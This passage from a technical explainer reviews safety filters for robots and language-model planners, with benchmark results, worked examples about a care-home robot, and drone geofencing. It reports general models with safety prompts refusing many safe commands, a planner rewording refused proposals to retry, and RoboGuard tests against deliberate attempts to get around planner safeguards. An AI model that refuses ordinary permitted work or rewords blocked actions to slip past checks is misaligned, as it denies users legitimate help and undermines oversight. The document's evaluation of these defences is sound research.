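Reachability filters often pass the planner's commands through unchanged until the last moment, then switch to the fallback. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes this switch as abrupt and uses the filter's safety calculation as a barrier function to make the correction smoother. A learned filter can also block the task. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched at the last moment kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

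Some rules concern the order of events instead of distances, for instance "never open the gripper unless the cup is above a surface". A designer can write such a rule in formal logic and model the task as a finite set of situations and actions. An algorithm then finds the situations from which the robot could no longer avoid breaking the rule, and a filter called a shield blocks every action that leads to one. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, credit Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with this technique. They also describe a trade-off between covering many situations weakly and covering a few strongly. A shield is strong but narrow. It doesn't correct perception errors, so if the camera system reports that the cup is above the table when it is above Mrs Lee's lap, the shield lets the gripper open.

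| Method | What it needs to know | What it guarantees if that knowledge is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | The limit and the command | The present command is within the limit |
| Control barrier function | A valid h, the robot's state, and how commands change its motion | A robot that starts in the safe set stays there |
| Predictive filter | A fallback action, the robot's state, and a model to simulate both | A tested fallback is available at every step |
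| Reachability-based filter | A model of the robot's motion and a definition of failure | The filter intervenes only when it must, and its fallback is the best available |
| Logical shield | Formal rules and a finite model of the task | No permitted action leads to a broken rule |

### Results with vision-language-action models

VLAs need an outside filter because they can complete a task while knocking over things that have nothing to do with it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, preprint) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA without retraining it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, and a detector and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids and corrects any command that would bring them together. Each correction takes about 0.4 milliseconds to compute, fast enough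 for the filter to check every command. Filters that start from a list of forbidden objects can use ellipsoids in the same way.

The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tabletop scenes with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. Across 1,600 runs, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and 68.9% with the filter. The filter also raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly by keeping the arm from knocking obstacles in front of the objects it needed. But on the longest tasks, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers also tried the filter on a real arm but give no success counts for those trials.

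In another preprint, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran the published AEGIS code on the same scenes, with a different model to name the obstacle. Agarwal counted collisions in 30.75% of runs, almost exactly the rate Hu and colleagues had found.

These collisions occur despite a proof that under AEGIS the hand will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both obstacle and hand. Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions on errors in perception and on parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard. Agarwal's results support the second explanation, since extending the filter from the hand to the wrist and forearm cut collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. In a test with a moving obstacle, Agarwal's filter still had collisions in 18.4% of runs when it received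 the obstacle's exact shape and movement, so perception errors don't explain every collision. Some of the fault probably lies in the control, because the filter only approximates how the arm's links will move and its constraint leaves out the obstacle's velocity.

Agarwal's main experiment covered six conditions, five with moving obstacles and one with a stationary one. The full filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The benchmark uses a strict definition of a collision, counting one whenever the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre from where it should be. The share of runs in which the robot touched the obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

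These rates can't be compared directly with the care-home robot's allowance of one harmful contact in a million movements, because the benchmark deliberately puts an obstacle in the way on every run and the obstacle is never a person. But a filter that lets the arm touch an obstacle in roughly one run in eight could not meet that allowance without relying heavily on the other safeguards.

The filter often protects the obstacle but leaves the task unfinished. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. One reason is that the smallest safe change to a command may not get the robot around the obstacle. If a vase stands between the hand and the cup, the VLA keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps stopping the hand at the edge of the safe zone. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action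 Models* (2026), a preprint, makes this point and adds a preference for safe movements that lead around the obstacle. The underlying problem is older than VLAs. As the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) indicates, the filter can create resting points that attract the robot and hold it short of its goal.

Corrections can also lead to errors in the VLA's later commands. Hu and colleagues saw the filter lift the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data. The VLA then sometimes behaved erratically and failed to recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more varied demonstrations, to cover more of the positions a filter may push the robot into.

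*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraint earlier, while the VLA is still generating its movement. On the SafeLIBERO tasks that involve moving objects, 84% of runs were collision-free when averaged across scenes, compared with about 75% for AEGIS. However, AEGIS did better in four of the eight scenes, and runs with the newer method took about 50% more steps.

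### Results with language-model agents

A language-model planner works with descriptions, so a filter for it may have to judge danger from text. In the conference paper *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a small language model with 1 billion parameters. ReGuard predicts whether a proposed action leaves any way to avoid failure later and, if none remains, supplies a safer action. It learned both tasks by reinforcement learning from the eventual outcomes of actions, such as collisions several steps later.

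In the main test, a simulated car moved among obstacles at constant speed and could only steer. The models received each obstacle's distance and angle as text. When each system steered throughout, the results were as follows.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
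| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, not fine-tuned | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so a current one might do better without fine-tuning. The comparison between the two trained models is more informative, because both began as general language models and differed mainly in what they learned from. The model that learned from ratings of single actions did worse than the one that learned from the consequences.

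Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter that took over from three other language models only when it predicted failure. With all three, it produced more safe arrivals than the alternatives. One alternative was a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used text filter that can refuse an output but not replace it. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash at the next step. Like a speed cap that applies only near a wall, it often intervened too late for the car to steer clear.

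ReGuard flagged in advance only 56% of the actions after which its fallback failed to keep the car safe. It overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, which makes a filter intervene too late.

Two smaller tests went beyond driving. In the first, a shopping agent could remove only a few items from a cart and had to get the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while smaller models without ReGuard's training succeeded with 4 or 5. In the second, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who heeded only advice that sounded urgent, it fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this test measured only how persuasively it could word a warning.

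The method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, and a definition of failure that stays fixed after training. Collisions between a car and simple obstacles are easy to simulate. Using the method in a care home would require simulations of how frail residents move and what injures them, which are much harder to validate.

### Where filters break

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot. If the care-home robot is carrying a heavy load, it might brake at only 1.5 m/s² while its filter assumes 2 m/s². At 1 m/s, a filter that waits until the last moment starts braking 0.25 m from the margin. The robot then crosses the margin at 0.5 m/s and stops about 8 cm beyond it. The barrier filter with α = 5 starts braking 0.45 m from the margin, and the robot overshoots by only about 2 mm. Braking early therefore compensates for some errors that the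 designer didn't foresee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of its safe set. A designer who can bound the disturbance can widen the margin to allow for it.

Delay also reduces the reserve. The simplest correction is to subtract the distance the robot covers before it reacts. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s and 0.4 m from the margin has a reserve of 0.05 m instead of 0.15 m. Old information about an obstacle has a similar effect. Agarwal found that the collision rate stayed between about 23% and 25% as long as the filter updated the obstacle's position at least once a second. With updates every four seconds, it reached 30%, no better than never updating. Those obstacles moved at only 5 cm/s, whereas a nurse walking at 1.6 m/s moves 32 times as fast,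 so an update interval that worked in this experiment could be far too long in a corridor.

Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. Suppose the robot is carrying Mrs Lee's water, and a second constraint limits braking to 0.3 m/s² so that the cup doesn't spill. At 0.4 m from the margin, the first constraint requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s², so no command satisfies both. The designer can decide in advance that spilled water is better than a collision and have the filter relax the braking limit. Alternatively, the filter can assume from the start that the robot can brake at no more than 0.3 m/s². The two constraints then no longer conflict, but the stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 0.25 m to 1.67 m, and the robot has to move slowly through much of the building.

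The software's response when it finds no solution matters as much as the constraints. Agarwal's filter records the problem and sends the VLA's original command to the motors, even though the filter may have been trying to correct that command. This may be tolerable in an experiment that measures how often collisions occur. On the care-home robot, it would remove the protection when the situation was most constrained, so the software should switch to a fallback instead.

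The filter needs that fallback, and Kim, Menon and colleagues note that all three filters they compare depend on its quality. Braking is a good fallback for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor. But if the robot is pouring tea when the filter intervenes, holding still keeps the pot tilted and the tea flowing, and backing away could pour it over the table or Mrs Lee. The safe response is to tilt the pot upright first, so the filter has to intervene early enough to leave time for that.

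## Forbidden objects and people

A safety filter can protect an object only if its software can identify it. AEGIS, for example, used a vision-language model to pick out one critical obstacle and did not protect anything else on the table. A denylist specifies in advance what needs protection.

Suppose a nurse asks the care-home robot to clear Mrs Lee's bedside table, which holds a cup, a magazine and a small blue box with her pills for the week. Before the shift, someone added the rule "do not pick up medicines" to the robot's denylist. The vision system has to link that rule to the blue box, which is the grounding step. When the planner proposes "pick up the blue box", the plan gate checks the action against the denylist, finds a match and blocks it. The planner then has to leave the box or ask the nurse.

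Each step can go wrong. Whoever wrote the list may have forgotten inhalers. The vision system may mistake the pill box for a sewing kit. The planner may propose "sweep everything into the tray", which mentions nothing on the list, or it may reword a refused proposal and try again.

### Ways to state a rule

The simplest denylist entry names one particular object, such as the oxygen concentrator in Mrs Lee's room. Staff can put a printed marker on it so that the robot recognises it easily, but a replacement machine has no protection until someone adds it to the list. An entry can also name a class, such as medicines. This covers new items automatically, but the vision system then has to recognise everything in the class, including a tablet in a paper cup or a tube of medicated cream that looks like toothpaste.

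Logical formulas can add conditions and an order of events. In temporal logic, which describes what must hold at each moment of a plan, the rule against grasping people is

always not grasp(person)

and a rule that lets the robot fetch medicine once a nurse has agreed is

not pick_up(medicine) until nurse_confirms

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) uses a variant called signal temporal logic, which also measures how close a robot came to breaking a rule. Take the rule that the gripper must always stay at least 5 cm from the oxygen dial. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the score for a run is

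ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − 5 cm during the run

With a 5 cm limit, a closest approach of 7 cm gives a ρ of +2 cm, and one of 3 cm gives −2 cm. The run counts as safe if ρ is not negative. The benchmark has eight families of rules and applies only the relevant ones to each task. It scores recorded runs and doesn't intervene in them. In the results, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for physical tasks, policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes, so task success is a poor substitute for such rules.

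Ordinary language is the easiest way to write a rule, but the rule needs separate software to enforce it, because a planner may not follow its instructions. The same review describes experiments in which AI agents instructed to avoid obstacles still displaced them in most episodes. The agents mentioned the obstacles in their written reasoning but did not account for them in their plans. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports that adding a safety rule to a VLA's instruction can have little effect on its movements.

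Some dangers don't fit any of these kinds of object list. A power strip under a plant is harmless until somebody waters the plant, as Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EMBGUARD*. Listing power strips would also stop the robot from moving the strip out of the way, which is the safe thing to do. Their system, EmbGuard, therefore judges a camera image and a proposed action together. They trained two small models on 15,100 such pairs, most of which share a scene or an action with a pair that has the opposite answer. They report results on a par with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without that training, an open model with 235 billion parameters judged 49.5% of the 329 test cases correctly, about the same as chance.

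### Recognising what the rule covers

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested grounding with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that Google DeepMind's robotics team built in September 2025. One part has 164 images, each with a rule about what the robot can or may handle. In one example, each arm can carry 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and anything heavier is off limits. The model has to point to the objects it may handle under the rule. Human raters drew boxes around the objects that broke each rule, and a single point inside a box counted as a violation.

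The major models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The leading models had the most trouble with rules about the shape and type of the gripper, though GPT-5 had as much trouble with rules about materials. These rates don't predict how often a robot would pick a forbidden object at work, because the researchers designed the images to be difficult and every image contained at least one violating object. The models are also a year old.

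The other parts of ASIMOV-2.0 suggest that the models' main weakness was perception. When they read a description of a scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. With video, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

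Jindal and colleagues used 200 further images to train a Gemini Robotics model to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. After this training, the model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models.

Google's current model for this kind of reasoning is Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and in detecting people, and puts the model ahead of its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models. A gain over ER 1.6 doesn't show how often the new model still chooses a forbidden object. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says ER 2 can safely stop a robot if someone comes too close.

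Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare, which would probably rule out using it to recognise medicines for the care-home robot. The earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 was designed to stop when people entered its working area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

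A model must also be able to indicate that an object is absent. In an example from Google DeepMind (2026), ER 1.6 counts the tools in a picture and correctly does not point to anything for a wheelbarrow and a drill that aren't there. If a model always points to something, a rule protecting an inhaler that is in another room will be applied to the wrong object.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, so a rule that protected pedestrians would not have covered her. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting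 where she would go. It also was not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and it faulted Uber's safety procedures too.

In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea seized a worker who was inspecting it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the machine had apparently mistaken him for a box of peppers. A police official disputed this, telling the Associated Press that the machine was too simple to confuse a person with a box and that the man may have triggered it by approaching with a box in his hands. On either account, the arm had no effective way to detect that a person was there.

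These cases are a reason to protect people even when the vision system has not confidently identified them as people. The care-home robot could treat anything large and unidentified as a person until the vision system establishes otherwise, though it would then sometimes stop unnecessarily for objects such as laundry trolleys.

### Checking a plan against the rules

In the simplest plan gate, software checks each proposed action against the rules and makes the planner try again if the action breaks one. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists one such system, Safety Chip, which uses temporal rules. Engineers have to write these rules for a known environment, but a care-home robot keeps encountering new objects.

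*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model to adapt general rules to the scene. Before the robot starts work, the designer gives RoboGuard a list of the functions the robot can perform and a few rules in plain language. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives the robot's map, a graph showing which places connect and from which places the robot can reach each object.

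A language model separate from the planner then applies each rule to the objects on the map and outputs the result as a logical formula. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions. If the map shows a cup and an oxygen dial, and the robot can grasp things, the model might output "always not grasp(oxygen_dial)". It joins the formulas for all the rules with "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them.

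Conventional software does the rest, converting the combined formula into a state machine and feeding the planner's actions through it in order. For the rule about the dial, the machine starts in a safe state and leaves it permanently if the plan contains grasp(oxygen_dial). If the machine ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the safety formula instead, which the robot's next actions must satisfy.

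Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always complies with the formulas, whatever the planner proposed, but not that the formulas are right. The system's failures came from rules the language model had missed or misjudged, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The tests used GPT-4o both as the planner of a wheeled robot and as the model that wrote the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, worded each in ten ways and tried them in three simulated environments, making 210 runs per condition. Against deliberate attempts to get around the planner's own safeguards, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%. When harmful requests were stated plainly, the planner nearly always refused them even without RoboGuard, and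 the share fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. On a physical robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all the harmless tasks, though there were only ten. Without the step-by-step reasoning, the failure rate in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard can only protect people and objects that are on the robot's map. In one physical test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them and let the robot explore. It added a rule once the robot had found someone. If the mapping software fails to detect a person under a blanket, RoboGuard will have no rule to protect them.

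These tests mostly concern harm that somebody asks for. A nurse's requests are well meant, so the danger is more likely to come from something she didn't mention. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) argue that checking plans against constraints finds only what an engineer thought of and "is structurally blind to everything else". Their system, SafeGate, examines each command before any planning starts.

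A language model first checks the task, the surroundings and the person being served for four kinds of hazard: physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as a bag left where someone could trip over it. It must also list relevant facts it hasn't been given. For "bring Mrs Lee her tea", these might include how hot the tea is and whether her hands are steady.

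SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that the researchers wrote, which contains the conditions that would prevent the harm. The decision follows fixed rules, without a language model. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to a human if it lacks critical information, if it can't tell whether a severe hazard is preventable, or if no template fits. Otherwise, it authorises the command.

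An authorised command comes with a contract. For the tea, the contract could require the robot to keep the cup upright, forbid it to open the gripper until the cup is on a surface, and make it halt if a hand comes near the hot cup. SafeGate checks the plan against these conditions by working through it step by step without running it, and rejects the command if repeated repairs don't fix the plan. During the task, a monitor checks the same conditions before and after each action. After a violation, it halts the robot and refuses all further actions, which is a poor fallback while the robot is pouring.

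Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, another constraint-based system, SELP, and two general models given a safety prompt. Their benchmark has 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% |
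| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 12.0% | 0% |

RoboGuard's 39% is much higher than the 2.3% in its developers' tests because the two benchmarks contain different dangers. RoboGuard did well when someone asked for harm but badly when the harm arose from the circumstances. The two general models accepted nothing unsafe, but only by holding back a large share of the safe commands, such as bringing a towel from a shelf.

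The benchmark probably favored SafeGate, because the same researchers built it and wrote the hazard templates. In a further test with 30 simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard let 28 through, but every scenario was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. The researchers report only qualitative results for the physical robot.

SafeGate was also weak at asking questions, although deferral is its main novelty. It deferred on 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, whereas GPT-4o deferred on 91.3%. One command in the study is to bring a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, with no indication of what is in it. A gate should stop and ask about this kind of command in a care home, where the fridge may hold both juice and liquid medicine.

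### Checking movements, including indirect contact

The motor gate has to prevent accidental contact that the plan doesn't mention, so it also needs the current set of forbidden objects. Tabbara and colleagues built a filter that takes this information as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". It is a learned version of the reachability filter, which estimates whether failure is still avoidable. Earlier filters of this kind had a fixed definition of failure, so engineers had to retrain them whenever the rule changed.

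At each moment, the filter receives the sentence, a view of the scene, a view from a camera on the wrist and the readings from the robot's joints. The vision-language part of an existing VLA, π0.5, condenses these inputs into 2,048 numbers. A second network then scores how safe the robot would remain, at worst, if it made the proposed movement and then did its best to stay safe. If the score is high enough, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it generates a set of alternatives, including small variations on the original command, and chooses the closest one to the original that scores as safe.

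Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation, with 50 scenes per task and a controller that was not designed to follow the rule. When the robot moved a block past the named objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. When the robot wiped a table, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6.4%. In the block task, collisions also occurred in 46% of runs when the filter was given the exact position of every object, which suggests that better vision alone would not have lowered the collision rate.

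The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. In scenes with two objects, the controller drove the arm towards the forbidden object in one run and towards the permitted one in the next. The arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it barely distinguished between them. This weakness would matter in a care home, where new objects arrive constantly.

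A robot can also hit a forbidden object indirectly, by pushing something else into it. Suppose a cup 8 cm wide stands 3 cm from Mrs Lee's oxygen dial, and the gripper touches the far side of the cup, 11 cm from the dial. If the gripper pushes the cup 3 cm, the cup hits the dial while the gripper is still 8 cm away. A rule that keeps the gripper 5 cm from the dial would allow this. One remedy is to count anything the arm holds or pushes as part of the arm. The arm is then 3 cm from the dial as soon as the gripper touches the cup, which is within the 5 cm limit, so the filter blocks the push.

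Tabbara and colleagues' filter treats an object the arm is holding as part of the arm, but not an object the arm pushes. Pushing is harder because the software must predict how things will slide, tip or spill. A separate test used a wider definition of failure, in which a named object counts as disturbed if the robot, or anything it holds or pushes, has moved, tilted or wetted it. The researchers tested whether eleven vision-language models could distinguish 250 failures from 250 safe situations. The best overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 95.2% of the safe situations but only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 detected 52.8% of the failures, and several open models detected almost none. Part of the difficulty is that each model was given only a single moment, and a pill box that has slid a few centimetres looks much like an untouched one. To detect that kind of failure, a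 monitor needs a record of where each protected object was before the robot began.

### What a small miss rate adds up to

Suppose the care-home robot makes 3,000 movements a day over three shifts, and in 50 of them the planner proposes to touch something on the denylist. If the check misses 2% of those proposals, the expected number of forbidden contacts is

50 × 0.02 = 1 per day

The chance of at least one forbidden contact on any given day is 64%. Many will do no harm, such as when the robot lifts a pill box and puts it down again, but some will leave a tablet on the floor or a dial in the wrong position. To limit forbidden contacts to one a year, the check could miss no more than 1 proposal in 18,250.

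Existing tests are far too small to demonstrate such a rate. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands in its benchmark, but a gate that misses 2% of unsafe commands would have about a 13% chance of the same result. The result is therefore compatible with one forbidden contact a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 1 in 18,250 unsafe proposals would take about 55,000 in a row without a miss.

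A stricter check will also refuse more of the 2,950 permitted movements. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about 30 needless refusals a day. Staff who handle these may start to approve everything or switch the check off.

Adding a second check looks more promising. If it also misses 2%, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, both fail on the same proposal once in 2,500 times, or once every 50 days. But two neural networks that use the same camera image will often both miss the pill box behind the vase. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. A radio tag on the pill box would be a better second check, because it doesn't depend on the camera.

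The easiest improvement may be to reduce the number of proposals. If staff keep medicines in a locked drawer and proposals fall from 50 a day to 5, the same 2% miss rate gives one forbidden contact every ten days.

### Listing what is permitted instead

The alternative to a denylist is an allowlist, a list of permitted targets with everything else refused. Computer security specialists have long preferred this approach. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so users soon complain, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through, which may go unnoticed.

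The same argument applies to the care home. If the staff forget to put Mrs Lee's cup on an allowlist, the robot won't fetch it and a nurse corrects the list the same morning, but they may discover that insulin pens are missing from a denylist only after the robot has thrown one away.

The usual objection to listing everything a robot may touch is that nobody can complete the list for a care home, where new objects keep arriving. When a resident receives a birthday present or a visitor leaves a scarf on a chair, the robot has to refuse to touch the object or ask a nurse. If it asked about thirty unfamiliar objects a day, the nurses would have thirty questions to answer. Factory robots avoid this problem because they handle the same parts all year.

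The reply is strong, but incomplete knowledge is a problem for denylists too. Obi and colleagues accept that no human-written library can cover every hazard in a home, so SafeGate defers when it finds a hazard without a template. This is refusal by default, but only for hazards its language model detects. If the model detects none, SafeGate authorises the command, as a denylist would.

An allowlist can be more manageable if it describes properties instead of naming objects. The care-home robot might be allowed to pick up anything that weighs less than a kilogram and is dry, cool, blunt and unbreakable. ASIMOV-2.0 includes such rules under "permissible objects", where a model has to judge from an image whether something is fragile or liquid. With a rule like this, the robot could pick up the scarf without asking the nurse. But the rule depends on visual judgement, which the models in that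 benchmark struggled with. It would also allow a pill box, so medicines would still need their own prohibition.

Another option is a short allowlist for each task. While bringing water, the robot may touch only the cup, the tap, the tray and Mrs Lee's table. The list should come from a template for the task, because a planner that wrote its own list could include the wrong objects. Tabbara and colleagues tested something close to this in a block-stacking task, where the filter's sentence named the only block the robot should grasp next. The unfiltered controller always went for the wrong block. With the filter, the robot grasped only correct blocks in 80% of three-block runs and 64% of four-block runs. It completed the stack in 52% of the three-block runs and none of the four-block runs.

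A robot with an allowlist still needs to recognise people. The South Korean arm in effect had an allowlist with one entry, boxes, and a man was within reach when it detected a match. The rule against grasping people therefore has to override every permission, even a correct one. If Mrs Lee is already holding the cup that the robot may pick up, the arm should wait until she lets go.

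## Forbidden places and protected sites

A denylist can name places as well as objects. The care-home robot's list might include the medicine room, the top of the stairs and, at night, the residents' bedrooms. Software enforces these entries by comparing the robot's position with areas on a map. It doesn't have to recognise anything, so the rule still works in the dark or when a blanket covers whatever needs protection. The rule can fail if the robot is wrong about where it is, or if the map is inaccurate or out of date.

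Suppose Mrs Lee asks that the robot stay out of her room at night, then moves from room 4 to room 9. If nobody updates the denylist, the robot will avoid room 4 and drive into room 9. The software decides by room number and map position, so a better camera wouldn't prevent this.

### How a geofence works

Engineers call a software boundary of this kind a geofence. The boundary is a set of coordinates, and the designer adds a buffer outside it to allow for errors in the robot's measured position and for its stopping distance. The software keeps calculating the robot's distance from the boundary as it moves. When the robot reaches the buffer, the software responds, for instance by braking the robot or turning it away.

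Take an outdoor delivery robot that drives at 4 m/s and whose satellite position may be wrong by 3 m. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop, plus 1 m for the quarter of a second before the brakes act. The buffer is therefore

3 m + 5 m = 8 m

and the robot has to brake or turn when it measures 8 m to the line. If the measurement is 3 m too high, the robot is really 5 m away and stops exactly at the line.

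The stopping distance grows quickly with speed. At 8 m/s the same robot needs 18 m to stop and a buffer of 21 m, while at 2 m/s a buffer of 4.5 m is enough. If the software checks only once a second, a robot at 4 m/s can travel another 4 m before the next check, which widens the buffer from 8 m to 12 m. An error of 2 m in the drawn boundary would add 2 m more.

The 3 m allowance may also be too small, because a stated position error often covers only 95% of readings. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 1 reading in 40 is wrong by more than 3 m in the dangerous direction. An allowance of about 7.3 m would reduce that to one in a million. Even this may be too little in a city, where tall buildings reflect satellite signals and can shift many readings in a row in the same direction.

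Wide buffers take up space that the robot could have used. If a path 10 m wide runs between two forbidden areas, an 8 m buffer on each side closes it. If the safety filter counts only the robot's speed towards a boundary, a robot driving straight along the path needs just the 3 m allowance for position error on each side, which leaves a strip 4 m wide. Indoors, a 3 m error is larger than most corridors are wide, so the care-home robot would have to find its position with laser scanners and a plan of the building. With an error of 10 cm and a stopping distance of 35 cm at 1 m/s, it would start braking 45 cm before the door of the medicine room.

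Stopping makes sense when a robot reaches a forbidden area from outside, but the robot may already be inside if someone has just drawn a new zone around it. Software that blocks every movement within the zone would trap it there, so the rule has to permit movements that lead out. A robot that has lost track of its position entirely can't tell whether it is inside or outside. A wheeled robot can stop and call for help, but a drone eventually has to land, possibly in the area it was supposed to avoid.

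Surgical robots use the same mechanism at the scale of millimetres. Before an operation, the surgeon marks a forbidden region, such as the tissue around a nerve, on a scan. The controller tracks the tool and resists or stops any movement into that region. If the tracking error is 1 mm and the tool needs 0.5 mm to stop, the buffer is 1.5 mm. The scan can go out of date within minutes because soft tissue shifts when the surgeon cuts it.

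### Who keeps the list and who can override it

The drone manufacturer DJI once enforced no-fly zones on its own customers. According to Fortune (2015), its drones compared their GPS position with a map, warned the user through an app and would not enter restricted airspace. The airspace-data company AirMap was working with DJI to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events, so two private companies maintained much of the list of restricted areas.

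In the United States, DJI gave up both roles on 13 January 2025. It replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", according to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025). Pilots who approach one now get an alert but can keep flying, though they still need the FAA's permission, according to Newsshooter. DJI had begun making this change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

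DJI (2025) says the update follows those European changes and fits the aims of Remote ID, the FAA's requirement that drones broadcast their identity and position. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* gives another reason, which is that regulation places final responsibility on the operator. DJI also told customers that the system had always been "an educational – not an enforcement – tool", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from entering restricted airspace.

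DJI could have adopted the FAA's map and continued to enforce it with automatic blocks. The FAA restricts the airspace, so it should know the current restrictions. The blocks stopped pilots who had no idea they were near an airport, whereas a warning helps only if the pilot reads and heeds it. However, automatic blocks can also stop pilots who have permission to fly, because a manufacturer's map doesn't show who has it.

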